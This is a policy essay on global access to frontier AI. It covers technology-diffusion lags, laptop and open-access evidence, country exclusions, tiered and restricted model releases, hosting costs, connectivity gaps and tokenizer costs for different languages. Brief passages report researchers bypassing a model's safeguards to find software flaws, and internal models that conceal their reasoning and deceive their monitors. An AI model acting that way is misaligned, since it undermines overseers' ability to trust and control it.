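Intelsat is a single case and might be unusual. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) looked for a general pattern in 25 technologies, from mechanised spinning to the internet, across 139 countries and two centuries.

They start by observing that a technology tends to spread along a curve of roughly the same shape everywhere. When the logarithm of the number of telephone lines relative to GDP is plotted over time, each country's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. A country that got telephones later has a curve further to the right, and this sideways shift is its adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use there. A country that uses telephones less, even long after they arrived, has a lower curve. This vertical shift reflects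 its intensity of use, or how much it uses the technology relative to the size of its economy.

In simplified form, the curve is

ln(use ÷ GDP) = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

where *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so that *t* − *τ* − *D* is the number of years since the technology arrived. Comin and Mestieri let *a* and *D* differ between countries for each technology, and derive intensity from *a*. They assume that *b* and *c* are the same everywhere for a given technology. The full equation also adjusts for wages and general productivity.

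A made-up example shows how the two shifts work. With *b* set to 0 and *c* to 1, use grows in proportion to the years since arrival. A machine reaches country A 10 years after its invention, and A then adds 1 machine per $1 million of GDP each year. The machine reaches country B after 40 years, and B then adds half a machine per $1 million of GDP each year. The last two columns of the table give B's use if it had only one of these two disadvantages.

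| Years since invention | A | B | B, if the machine had arrived when it reached A | B, if its intensity matched A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 95 | 160 |

In year 50, B would gain more from having received the machine earlier than from using it as intensively as A does. From year 70 onwards, the reverse would be true. The effect of the delay shrinks over time, but B's lower intensity of use would permanently keep it at no more than half of A's level.

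If the machine had reached B only 3 years after A, differences in intensity would become the bigger problem in year 16, just 6 years after A got the machine. Shorter delays between countries make these differences important much sooner. This matters for AI because a new model can become available in most countries within days.

The example also shows how Comin and Mestieri can estimate a lag without a record of when a technology arrived. Between years 50 and 51, A goes from 40 machines to 41, an increase of 2.5%. B goes from 5 to 5.5, an increase of 10%. B's faster growth shows that it started later, because a country that adds machines at a steady rate and has just grown by 10% must have started about 10 years ago.

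Intensity adjusts for the size of the economy, so it understates the differences in how people live. If country A's GDP per head were ten times country B's, B would have a tenth as many machines per person at equal intensity, and a twentieth at half of A's intensity.

### What converged and what diverged

Across all the technologies and countries, the average adoption lag was 42 years. Lags have become much shorter and have shrunk fastest outside the West, which Comin and Mestieri define as 17 countries in Western Europe and North America plus Japan, Australia and New Zealand. On their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one, while a technology invented in 1983 took roughly 11 and 14 years.

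The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. On the same kind of trend, non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 at about 55% of Western intensity, and one from 1983 at about 24%. Intensity here is a quantity in the model, so these percentages are not simple ratios of machines. In the model, a 1% increase in a country's intensity raises its output from the technology by about 4.6%.

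The estimates for individual technologies are less regular than the trend. The table averages all countries with usable data, including Western ones, so its recent percentages are higher than 24%.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
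| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Most of the fall in intensity seems to have happened between the telegraph and the car. Relative to the West, poorer countries have used computers and mobile phones more intensively than cars. Comin and Mestieri consider a single drop around 1860, but find that a steady decline fits the data better. Even so, the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries, and the sample of countries changes from one technology to the next. The evidence that newer technologies have wider gaps in use than those of 1820 is reasonably good, but it is a much weaker basis for expecting AI to have a wider gap than the internet.

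### How much of the income gap this explains

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends into a model of economic growth, the simulated gap grew by a factor of 2.95, about three-quarters of the actual increase.

They then reran the simulation with one trend switched off at a time. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level, the ratio of Western to non-Western incomes was almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. Slow arrival accounted for half of the divergence during the nineteenth century, but lags later fell faster outside the West, which made up for it. When they held lags at their original length and let intensity diverge, the gap grew by a factor of 3.5. So in their model, the faster arrival of new technologies narrowed the income gap during the twentieth century, but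 the divergence in use widened it by more.

This result does not establish that low use of technology made countries poor. Bad schools or an unstable government could hold back both technology and income. The model assumes that technology raises productivity, and the simulation calculates what follows. But Comin and Mestieri did not adjust their technology estimates to match the history of incomes, so the close fit is some evidence for their model. The fit is looser for individual regions. From 1913 to 2000, Asian incomes grew by 1.38% a year in the simulation and 1.70% in reality, while African incomes grew by 1.06% in the simulation and 0.90% in reality.

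The lags are also uncertain because they depend on the assumption that the curve bends in the same way everywhere. If a country built its roads gradually, the shortage of roads might make the rise in cars look like late arrival. Comin and Mestieri could not reject the assumption for 94% of country-technology pairs, but short or noisy records make any such assumption hard to reject. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

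For benefit-sharing, the biggest limitation of the intensity measure is that it combines everything that affects how much a country uses a technology. Comin and Mestieri mention roads, credit, taxes and interest groups that obstruct new methods, but they do not try to separate their effects. A government that wanted to raise its intensity would learn from their work that the problem is serious, but not whether to build roads or reform its banks.

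Arrival also differs from formal access. A country might be free to buy tractors for decades before anyone there can afford one, and Comin and Mestieri would count those decades as part of the adoption lag. Their findings therefore can't show how much lifting bans or opening markets helped. They do show that wider use did not reliably follow once a technology was in use somewhere in a country, and so once at least some people there had both permission and the means to use it.

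### Free laptops in rural Peru

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems, because the schools or people who receive something differ from the others only by chance. One Laptop per Child, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2005, led to several such trials in Peru. Its designers wanted to make a sturdy $100 laptop for children in poor countries, but governments paid about $200 each. Peru bought 902,000 laptops, more than any other country.

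The Peruvian government chose schools that had electricity for the laptops, or supplied solar panels to those that didn't. It loaded each laptop with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, and planned 40 hours of training for teachers, but the laptops had no internet connection.

In one trial, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 318 rural primary schools after 15 months. The programme had raised computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 but had no measurable effect on test scores in mathematics or language. There were weaker signs of a gain in general cognitive skills.

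Fifteen months might be too short for teachers to work out how to use the laptops. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) therefore followed a separate group of 531 schools for ten years. They found no significant effect on pupils' academic performance, or on whether they finished primary or secondary school or enrolled at university.

The trial was large enough to make sizeable gains unlikely. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, put the largest plausible gains among second-grade pupils at 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to the 52nd percentile. The laptops may also have done some harm, as the share of pupils who moved up a year fell by 1 percentage point, from about 87%. The draft also reported that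 fewer pupils finished primary school on time, but this result could easily be due to chance.

The government later sent some laptops to the comparison schools, which had 0.4 per pupil by 2019. This would make any benefit harder to see. But *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results for the early years, when the difference in laptops between the two groups was greatest.

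A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools suggests what went wrong. Teachers in the programme were no better at using the laptops, other computers or the internet, although about 63% of them had received training, compared with 28% of teachers elsewhere. They used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than other teachers, who averaged 3.7 hours. Children did use the laptops more at home and became considerably better at operating them, but that skill carried over only slightly to ordinary computers and not at all to the internet.

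By the definitions used earlier, the children had formal access, equipment and power, and they adopted the laptops to some extent, but they gained little beyond knowing how to use that particular machine. Cueto and colleagues think teachers needed more help to build the laptops into their lessons. *LLMersion (2026)*, which presents an AI tool for learning languages at home, instead attributes the small gains to the software. On this view, nothing that ran on a cheap laptop in 2012 could hold a conversation with a child or correct a sentence.

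These two school trials don't show which explanation is right, since every school in the programme received the same software and the same offer of training. Other evidence gives each some support. Educational software has often raised test scores in poorer countries, but usually in after-school programmes that also gave children more teaching time. Cueto and colleagues cite a study of Peruvian schools that gained internet access, where scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five. The internet may have given those schools better material than the laptops contained, and they may have needed several years to learn how to use it. The study was not randomised, so something else about the schools could have caused the improvement.

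### Free journals in poor countries

Free access to scientific journals has a better record. A journal's subscription fee, like a chatbot's, limits substantive access. Even when the journal is free online, a scientist still needs an internet connection, a good education and the means to do her own research.

*Open access and global participation in science* (Evans and Reimer, 2009) measured how citations changed when articles became free, using data on 26 million articles in more than 8,000 journals. In general, free access increased citations only modestly, and a journal's first appearance online through a commercial service had a larger effect. In poor countries, free access had the larger effect, and free articles were much more likely to be cited.

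Free access raised citations of recent articles by about 8% on average. *Open access papers used more in developing world* (2009), a news report on the study, gives increases of around 5% in England and Germany, almost 25% in India and close to 30% in Brazil. In very poor countries, such as Afghanistan, Uganda and Nepal, the increase was only 12 to 16%.

Indian and Brazilian scientists plausibly had most of what they needed except the journals, so removing the fee helped them a great deal. English and German scientists could mostly read the journals already. Scientists in the poorest countries still faced other obstacles. James Evans pointed to poor electronic access, and to the difficulty of getting an education and becoming a scientist where incomes are very low.

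Percentages also hide how small the gains can be in countries with few scientists. Suppose researchers in one country cite a group of journals 10,000 times a year, and researchers in a much poorer country cite them 200 times. A 25% increase in the first country adds 2,500 citations, while a 14% increase in the second adds 28. But citations miss some benefits, since a doctor in Kampala who uses a free article to treat a patient better will probably never cite it.

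Phil Davis, who studied the effects of open access on citations, doubted that the study had isolated the effect of free access. He told Dolgin, in *Online access = more citations*, that better articles may be more likely to become free and would attract more citations anyway. Evans replied that he had compared the same articles before and after they became free, which is a good answer to that objection because it removes any fixed difference in quality. He added that the estimated effect was at least ten times larger when he compared different journals.

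Davis's criticisms in The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) are harder to dismiss. Evans and Reimer classified whole volumes of a journal as free or not, so they missed individual articles that authors had paid to make free. Most of the free articles in their data had spent months or longer behind a paywall, so the study provides little evidence about articles that are free from the start.

Davis had another explanation for the smaller effect in the poorest countries. Programmes such as HINARI and AGORA already gave many institutions there free access to subscription journals, and Evans and Reimer did not take this into account. If scientists in Uganda could already read a journal through HINARI, they had less to gain when it became free to everyone. The dip would then be a sign that an earlier benefit-sharing programme had worked, and only weak evidence of poor internet connections or a lack of training.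 HINARI covers medicine and AGORA covers agriculture, so if Davis is right, the dip should be deepest in those two fields and much shallower in, say, geology.

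## Who is permitted to use frontier AI

HINARI could help scientists in Uganda only because publishers agreed to give them access. AI companies already allow people in most countries to use their products. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each excluded fewer than ten UN member states.

The table updates their count using the companies' own lists: OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* (June 2026), Google's list of regions for the Gemini API (June 2026), and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* (April 2026). Ethiopia was missing from Anthropic's list, but the table leaves it out because Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reports that Claude was available there by the start of May.

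| Service | UN members excluded, January 2025 | UN members excluded, 2026 | Excluded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela |
| Gemini API | 7 | 9 | Afghanistan, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Syria |
| Claude | 9 | 20 | The eight that ChatGPT excludes, plus Afghanistan, Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen |

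The companies may not have become stricter, since the earlier count could have missed some countries. It did not mention Ethiopia, for example, where people had been using virtual private networks to reach Claude.

All three companies exclude the same seven countries, which have about a fifth of the world's people. Most of those people live in China, which has strong models of its own. The twelve countries served by ChatGPT but not Claude are mostly very poor, and several are at war. A hospital in Kinshasa, for example, is allowed to use ChatGPT but not Claude. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model that led on nearly all the benchmarks the company had tested. The hospital then had formal access to frontier AI, but not to the model that was probably the best.

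OpenAI publishes a list of the places it serves but no list of those it excludes, so a government whose country is missing may not know why. Sanctions explain some of the gaps, but a company might also leave out a small, poor country because it expects few customers there.

The rules also exclude some people and companies in permitted countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company blocks customers who use payment methods from unsupported countries, so a Syrian nurse who moved to Lebanon could lose her account by paying with her old card. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) tightened its rules for companies from restricted regions that operate elsewhere. The new rule bars any company with a Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean majority owner, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans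 companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. A phone company in Kenya with a Chinese parent would have to choose another developer's model.

### Grades of permission

A country can be on every list of permitted countries while its people get much less than the full model. *Beyond Release* describes a gradient from fully closed to fully open systems, with developers deciding separately whether to publish the weights, the training data and the code. By 2026, companies were also giving different users different versions of the same model.

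| Who may use the model | What they may do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Use it for whatever the company allows | Anthropic's Model 2 |
| Organisations that the developer has vetted | Use it with some safeguards removed | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Paying customers in served countries | Use it, except on some sensitive subjects | Claude Fable 5 |
| Free users in served countries | Use weaker models, with limits on some tools | ChatGPT's free plan |
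| Anyone with a suitable computer | Download, run and alter it | DeepSeek v3 |

Most limits on free accounts, such as subscription fees, restrict substantive access. OpenAI keeps its strongest models for paying users. Anthropic also keeps its best public model for paid plans, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Even subscribers don't always get the best model, because providers are short of chips. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for each use. By July, it had decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan still had to pay for each use after a one-time $100 credit.

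### What open weights grant, and what they cost to run

An open-weight licence permits a user to do much more than an account does. DeepSeek has released models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, share and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Other licences have more conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, bans certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, a threshold that hardly any clinic or ministry would reach.

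These licences don't provide a computer or anyone to run it. Suppose a health organisation wants to answer 15,000 questions a day, as Jacaranda does in Kenya, with each question taking 1,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer. DeepSeek v3 needs 8 Nvidia H200 chips, which *Beyond Release* priced at about $32,000 each in early 2025, or $256,000 for all eight. If they last four years, they cost $64,000 a year. A machine that draws 10 kilowatts day and night uses about $13,000 of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Two engineers on $30,000 each bring the total to about $137,000 a year. The lifespan, power use and salaries are assumptions, and the total leaves out the rest of the server, the cooling and a generator.

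The next table compares this with paying for the same questions through an API. Prices for Luna and Fable 5.2 are from late 2026, and DeepSeek's are from early 2025.

| Way of answering 15,000 questions a day | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna through an API | $1,900 |
| DeepSeek v3 through DeepSeek's API | $4,500 |
| DeepSeek v3 on the organisation's own machine | $137,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 through an API | $153,000 |

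The organisation would pay about 30 times as much to run DeepSeek v3 on its own machine as to have DeepSeek run it. The organisation's machine would be idle most of the time, whereas DeepSeek shares its machines among many customers. The two options would cost the same at around 460,000 questions a day, if one machine could handle that many.

Chip prices have changed since early 2025, but cheaper chips would not reverse this result. Even if a donor gave the organisation its chips, electricity and staff would still cost about $73,000 a year, or 16 times what DeepSeek would charge. The organisation might still pay that much for privacy and control.

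The organisation could get some of this independence more cheaply. A licence like DeepSeek's lets anyone host the model, so the organisation could rent it from one company and move to another if the first turned it away. It could also choose a smaller model, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which runs on a personal computer but is much weaker than the full model.

### Restricted releases in 2026

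In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company limited access to selected cyber defenders and organisations that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to customers in every country it serves.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, separate AI systems called classifiers now watched for requests that involved hacking, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing's members received Mythos 5, which is the same model without the restrictions on hacking.

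At launch, Fable 5 would not answer most questions about biology and chemistry. Most users would hardly notice these restrictions, but a malaria laboratory in Nairobi would. Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model without them. A laboratory little known abroad might find it harder to join that group than a famous one, even if its work is just as safe.

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic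 then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models.

The US government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first for a group of American organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

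The suspension probably did little direct harm, since few services could have come to depend on a model that was three days old. A similar order against an established model would be much more disruptive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients that such controls can apply to any internal tool that passes text to the model, and can treat use by a foreign employee as an export. Such an order would therefore cut off a Kenyan programmer at a company in Chicago as well as a hospital in Kenya.

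Companies are also withholding some abilities, or whole models, from the public. OpenAI decided in September to release its Astra model broadly but to give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that this was one of many exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By that account, Model 2 was not a finished product withheld from the public.

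More seriously, companies may stop releasing their frontier models. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). One option is to give outsiders access only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

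Other countries would then benefit mainly from what the companies chose to do with their models. According to the Axios report, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A mathematician in Dhaka can study the result, but she can't use the model on her own problems.

### The safety case for limits

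A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If a program's maintainers get the model a few weeks before anyone else, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers use it to find them. If everyone gets it on the same day, a criminal may exploit a flaw within hours, while a hospital with one overworked technician takes months to install the fix. Criminals and spies already use AI in this way. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

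Biology poses a harder problem, because the same skill can be used to treat disease or cause harm. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The models outperformed specialised ones, though nobody had trained them for this task. A scientist could use this ability to treat an inherited disease, but someone else could use it to design a dangerous virus. It is often impossible to tell the two apart from a single question, so it makes sense to check who is asking.

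Limits on access may also protect the people they exclude. A pandemic that began with a misused model would spread to countries with few doctors and little vaccine. A clinic in Malawi can also benefit from Project Glasswing without using Mythos. If a member repairs an operating system that the clinic uses, the clinic gets the repair with its next update. But it would get no such help with a patient database that a local firm wrote and no member examined.

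Good safeguards can also widen access, as they did when Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after restricting Mythos Preview. Outside testers in a reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of harmful answers, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, so these safeguards are far from perfect. But without them, Anthropic would have had to choose between a riskier release and no general release.

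The fears that Axios reported in November go beyond misuse. According to the report, the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning and give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Choosing trustworthy users would do little about a model that its own developer cannot control. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping such a model inside the company would do little either. If a company withheld the model but kept using it for research, other countries would lose most of the benefit and much of the danger would remain.

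### Leicht's warning about being cut off

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht takes these dangers seriously in *Cut Off*, but expects the response to leave most of the world with late and limited access. He wrote it after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and before the order of June 2026. He believes three pressures will reinforce one another.

Security is the most obvious of them. It includes the fear of distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. A company that spends billions on a model cannot easily recover the money if a rival can copy much of the model within six months, so it has good reason to check its customers more strictly.

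Leicht's next concern is compute. An AI company needs chips for every answer, whereas a software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost. When chips are scarce, serving one customer means turning away another, and a small foreign market has little bargaining power. He doubts greater efficiency will solve this, because it makes last year's abilities cheap while the newest ones remain expensive.

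The remaining pressure comes from the US government. Leicht expects that once officials can decide on security grounds who gets a model, they will use that power in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations. A new model might go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then to firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get limited products, and would get full use of the model only once its successor was going through the same stages.

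The events of June fit this description rather well, but prices fit it less well. Fable 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5. Competition also pushed Anthropic to put Fable 5 back into its more expensive subscriptions. A company that wants to grow has a strong motive to serve foreign customers when it has the chips and its government allows it.

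How much people would lose by being cut off from frontier AI depends on whether they need the best AI or merely good AI. Leicht thinks they need the best, because companies compete with one another and defenders compete with attackers. This is persuasive for a bank that has to keep out hackers, but much less so for the rural midwife, whose patient is no worse off if a hospital in Boston has a better model. She needs a correct answer, which a model from last year may well provide.

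Leicht wants governments to take the risks seriously, but he would rather reduce the need for limits by improving defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons and building many more data centres. He also suggests that other countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. That could suit a rich ally or a country with plenty of spare power, but it is of little use to a country that cannot reliably power its clinics.

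Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, focuses more on how governments and companies make these decisions. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, she describes the "securitisation" of frontier AI, meaning that officials treat access as an urgent threat and settle it among a small group, outside ordinary politics. Her main example is an American executive order of 2 June 2026, which asks companies to let the government preview certain models before anyone else. The threshold for which models qualify is classified.

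Hurel accepts that there are reasonable grounds for giving different users different access, but asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how an excluded party can appeal. She points out that the European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers published in the AI Act. She argues that without shared standards, each company has to negotiate alone with Washington and is easier to pressure. Some investors and executives also want clearer rules, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), although one founder warned that companies might train their models to game any benchmark the rules relied on.

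If the criteria were published, the Nairobi laboratory could at least find out what it had to do to qualify, but it might still be unable to meet them. A published rule that required an expensive security audit, for example, could exclude nearly every laboratory in Africa.

### How far open-weight models fill the gap

A country that loses access to American models can turn to open-weight models. Leicht estimates that developers such as DeepSeek are six to nine months behind the frontier. Hurel, in her RUSI essay, is sceptical of the evidence for such figures. She reports that some open models are close to the best closed ones on hacking tests, but that closed models remain better at the most difficult work. In the incident that led to the June order, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5, but on a task that Anthropic considered routine.

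If the lag is six to nine months, an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5 should arrive between December 2026 and March 2027. That delay is a minor inconvenience for answering patients' questions or planning lessons, but it could be very costly for a bank whose attackers already have the better model. The same delay matters more when AI improves faster, because the frontier moves further in that time.

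The lag could grow for other reasons. If distillation has helped Chinese developers keep up, the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block it may slow them down. If American companies stop selling access to their best models, open models could catch up with every model on public sale while falling further behind the best ones.

Access through open weights also depends on developers being willing and allowed to keep publishing them. Many of the best open-weight models come from China. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. If the Chinese government restricted such releases, these users could lose their supply of new models.

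Such a restriction would be less abrupt than the American order in June, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone at once. A Kenyan hospital that had already downloaded Qwen could keep using it, although its model would fall further behind the frontier each month.

A hospital that used Qwen through a Chinese company's API would have less secure access, because a wider restriction could also cover remote use. The hospital might then have to switch to a company outside China that hosted the same weights, if the licence allowed it.

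## What people need in order to use AI they are allowed to use

Most people who do not use frontier AI live in countries where its developers allow them to use it. They usually lack one or more of the things they need to use it or benefit from it, such as a phone, an internet connection, a model that works in their language, or a clinic that can act on its advice.

### Coverage and use

GSMA (2026), the trade body for mobile operators, counts more than 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet, although over 90% of them live within range of a mobile broadband network. Newsbeast's *Mobile internet* reports that about 270 million people have no signal (the coverage gap), while 3.1 billion have a signal but don't use it (the usage gap). Even if operators extended coverage to all 270 million and every one of them went online, the number offline would fall by only 8%.

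The usage gap is especially wide in Africa. Networks there cover 92% of people, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own devices, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that the continent's coverage gap shrank from 41% of the population in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points. These figures imply that the share of Africans online also rose, from about 15% to 27%, but more slowly than coverage. A new tower in a village where nobody owns a smartphone moves every resident from the coverage gap to the usage gap without making anyone worse off.

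Estimates of how many people are offline also depend on who counts as online. ITU (2025) puts the number at 2.2 billion, while the GSMA puts it at 3.4 billion. Much of the difference comes from 650 million people whom the GSMA leaves out of its main count of users because they go online only with a borrowed or shared phone. Sharing a phone can also limit what people use AI for. A woman who borrows her husband's phone can use a chatbot, but she may not have the privacy to ask it about contraception.

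Many of the people offline are children. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) counts 810 million women and 595 million men without mobile internet in low- and middle-income countries, a total of 1.4 billion adults. About 3.1 billion people in these countries are offline, so more than half of them are presumably under 18. Benefit-sharing does not need to put babies online, and a programme for farmers or nurses should start from the 1.4 billion adults.

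Internet use varies greatly with income. Only 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries, according to ITU data reported in *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026). Within low- and middle-income countries, rural adults are 28% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet, and women are 12% less likely than men. The gender gap is 26% in sub-Saharan Africa and 25% in South Asia. A pregnancy chatbot therefore has to reach some of the people least likely to be online.

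### Phones, data and electricity

Among people in low- and middle-income countries who have heard of mobile internet, the price of a handset is the biggest barrier to using it. At the end of 2025, a basic internet-enabled device cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44% of their monthly income. Semafor's *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa's connectivity, report says*, which drew on an earlier edition of the GSMA's research, put the figure at 87% for the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) puts the price of a 4G device, which costs more than a basic one, at 26% of monthly GDP per head in sub-Saharan Africa and 16% in other low- and middle-income countries.

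The GSMA estimates that pricing a basic device at $20 to $30 could make it affordable for 1.6 to 2.2 billion people. But prices are rising, partly because demand from AI data centres has made the memory in cheap phones more expensive. The companies building frontier AI are therefore making it slightly harder for poor people to use. Governments also raise prices by taxing handsets, though South Africa recently removed a luxury duty on the cheapest ones.

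Cheaper phones would not bring everyone online. About 70% of all the people in the usage gap lack a device of their own, but about two-thirds of the adults in the gap already have one, although it may be a basic phone. The other main barrier people report is a lack of literacy and digital skills.

Once someone is online, the quality of her connection affects which kinds of AI she can use. Typed questions and answers use very little data, so an old 3G phone is adequate. About 60% of mobile internet subscribers in Africa use a 3G smartphone or a simpler phone. Sending photographs or speaking with an AI takes more data. People in rich countries use nearly eight times as much mobile data as people in poor ones, according to CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*. A gigabyte became more affordable in 2025, but packages of 5 and 20 gigabytes did not.

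The need for electricity varies even more. Charging a phone takes a few watts, which a village shop can supply with a small solar panel. A clinic laboratory needs much more power, and needs it while the patient is there. A hospital running a large open-weight model on its own machine may need 10 kilowatts day and night. A lack of power is therefore a modest obstacle to asking a chatbot about pre-eclampsia and a serious obstacle to testing for it, and it often prevents hosting the model locally.

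Developers can avoid some of these obstacles by using older technology. *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* (林, 2026) describes a one-week trial in Kenya in which farmers reached Nia, an AI voice agent from the company MsingiAI, by making an ordinary phone call. They paid for airtime but didn't need a smartphone, a data plan or the ability to read. They could speak Swahili and switch to English. But the system had trouble with background noise and sometimes made things up, and a caller who has to repeat herself pays for the extra minutes. Nia removes the need for several complements but relies much more heavily on another, software that understands how farmers talk.

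### Why some languages cost more

A language model reads text as tokens, the units that companies charge for, rather than as letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the two units that most often appear side by side in a large collection of text, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this until it has a set number of tokens, often more than 100,000. If the collection is mostly English, it soon joins "t" and "h" into "th", then adds "e" to make "the", and common English words end up as one token each.

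A Yoruba word that rarely appears in the text used to build a tokenizer stays split into several tokens. The problem is worse for scripts such as Khmer, because a computer stores each Khmer character as three bytes and an English letter as one. If the tokenizer doesn't join those three bytes, a single character can take three tokens.

Researchers measure the result as a premium, which is the number of tokens in a translation divided by the number in the English original. A premium of 2 means that the same content takes twice as many tokens. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) calculated premiums for professional translations of 123 English news documents. The table gives some of them.

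| Language | OpenAI | Google Gemma 3 | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

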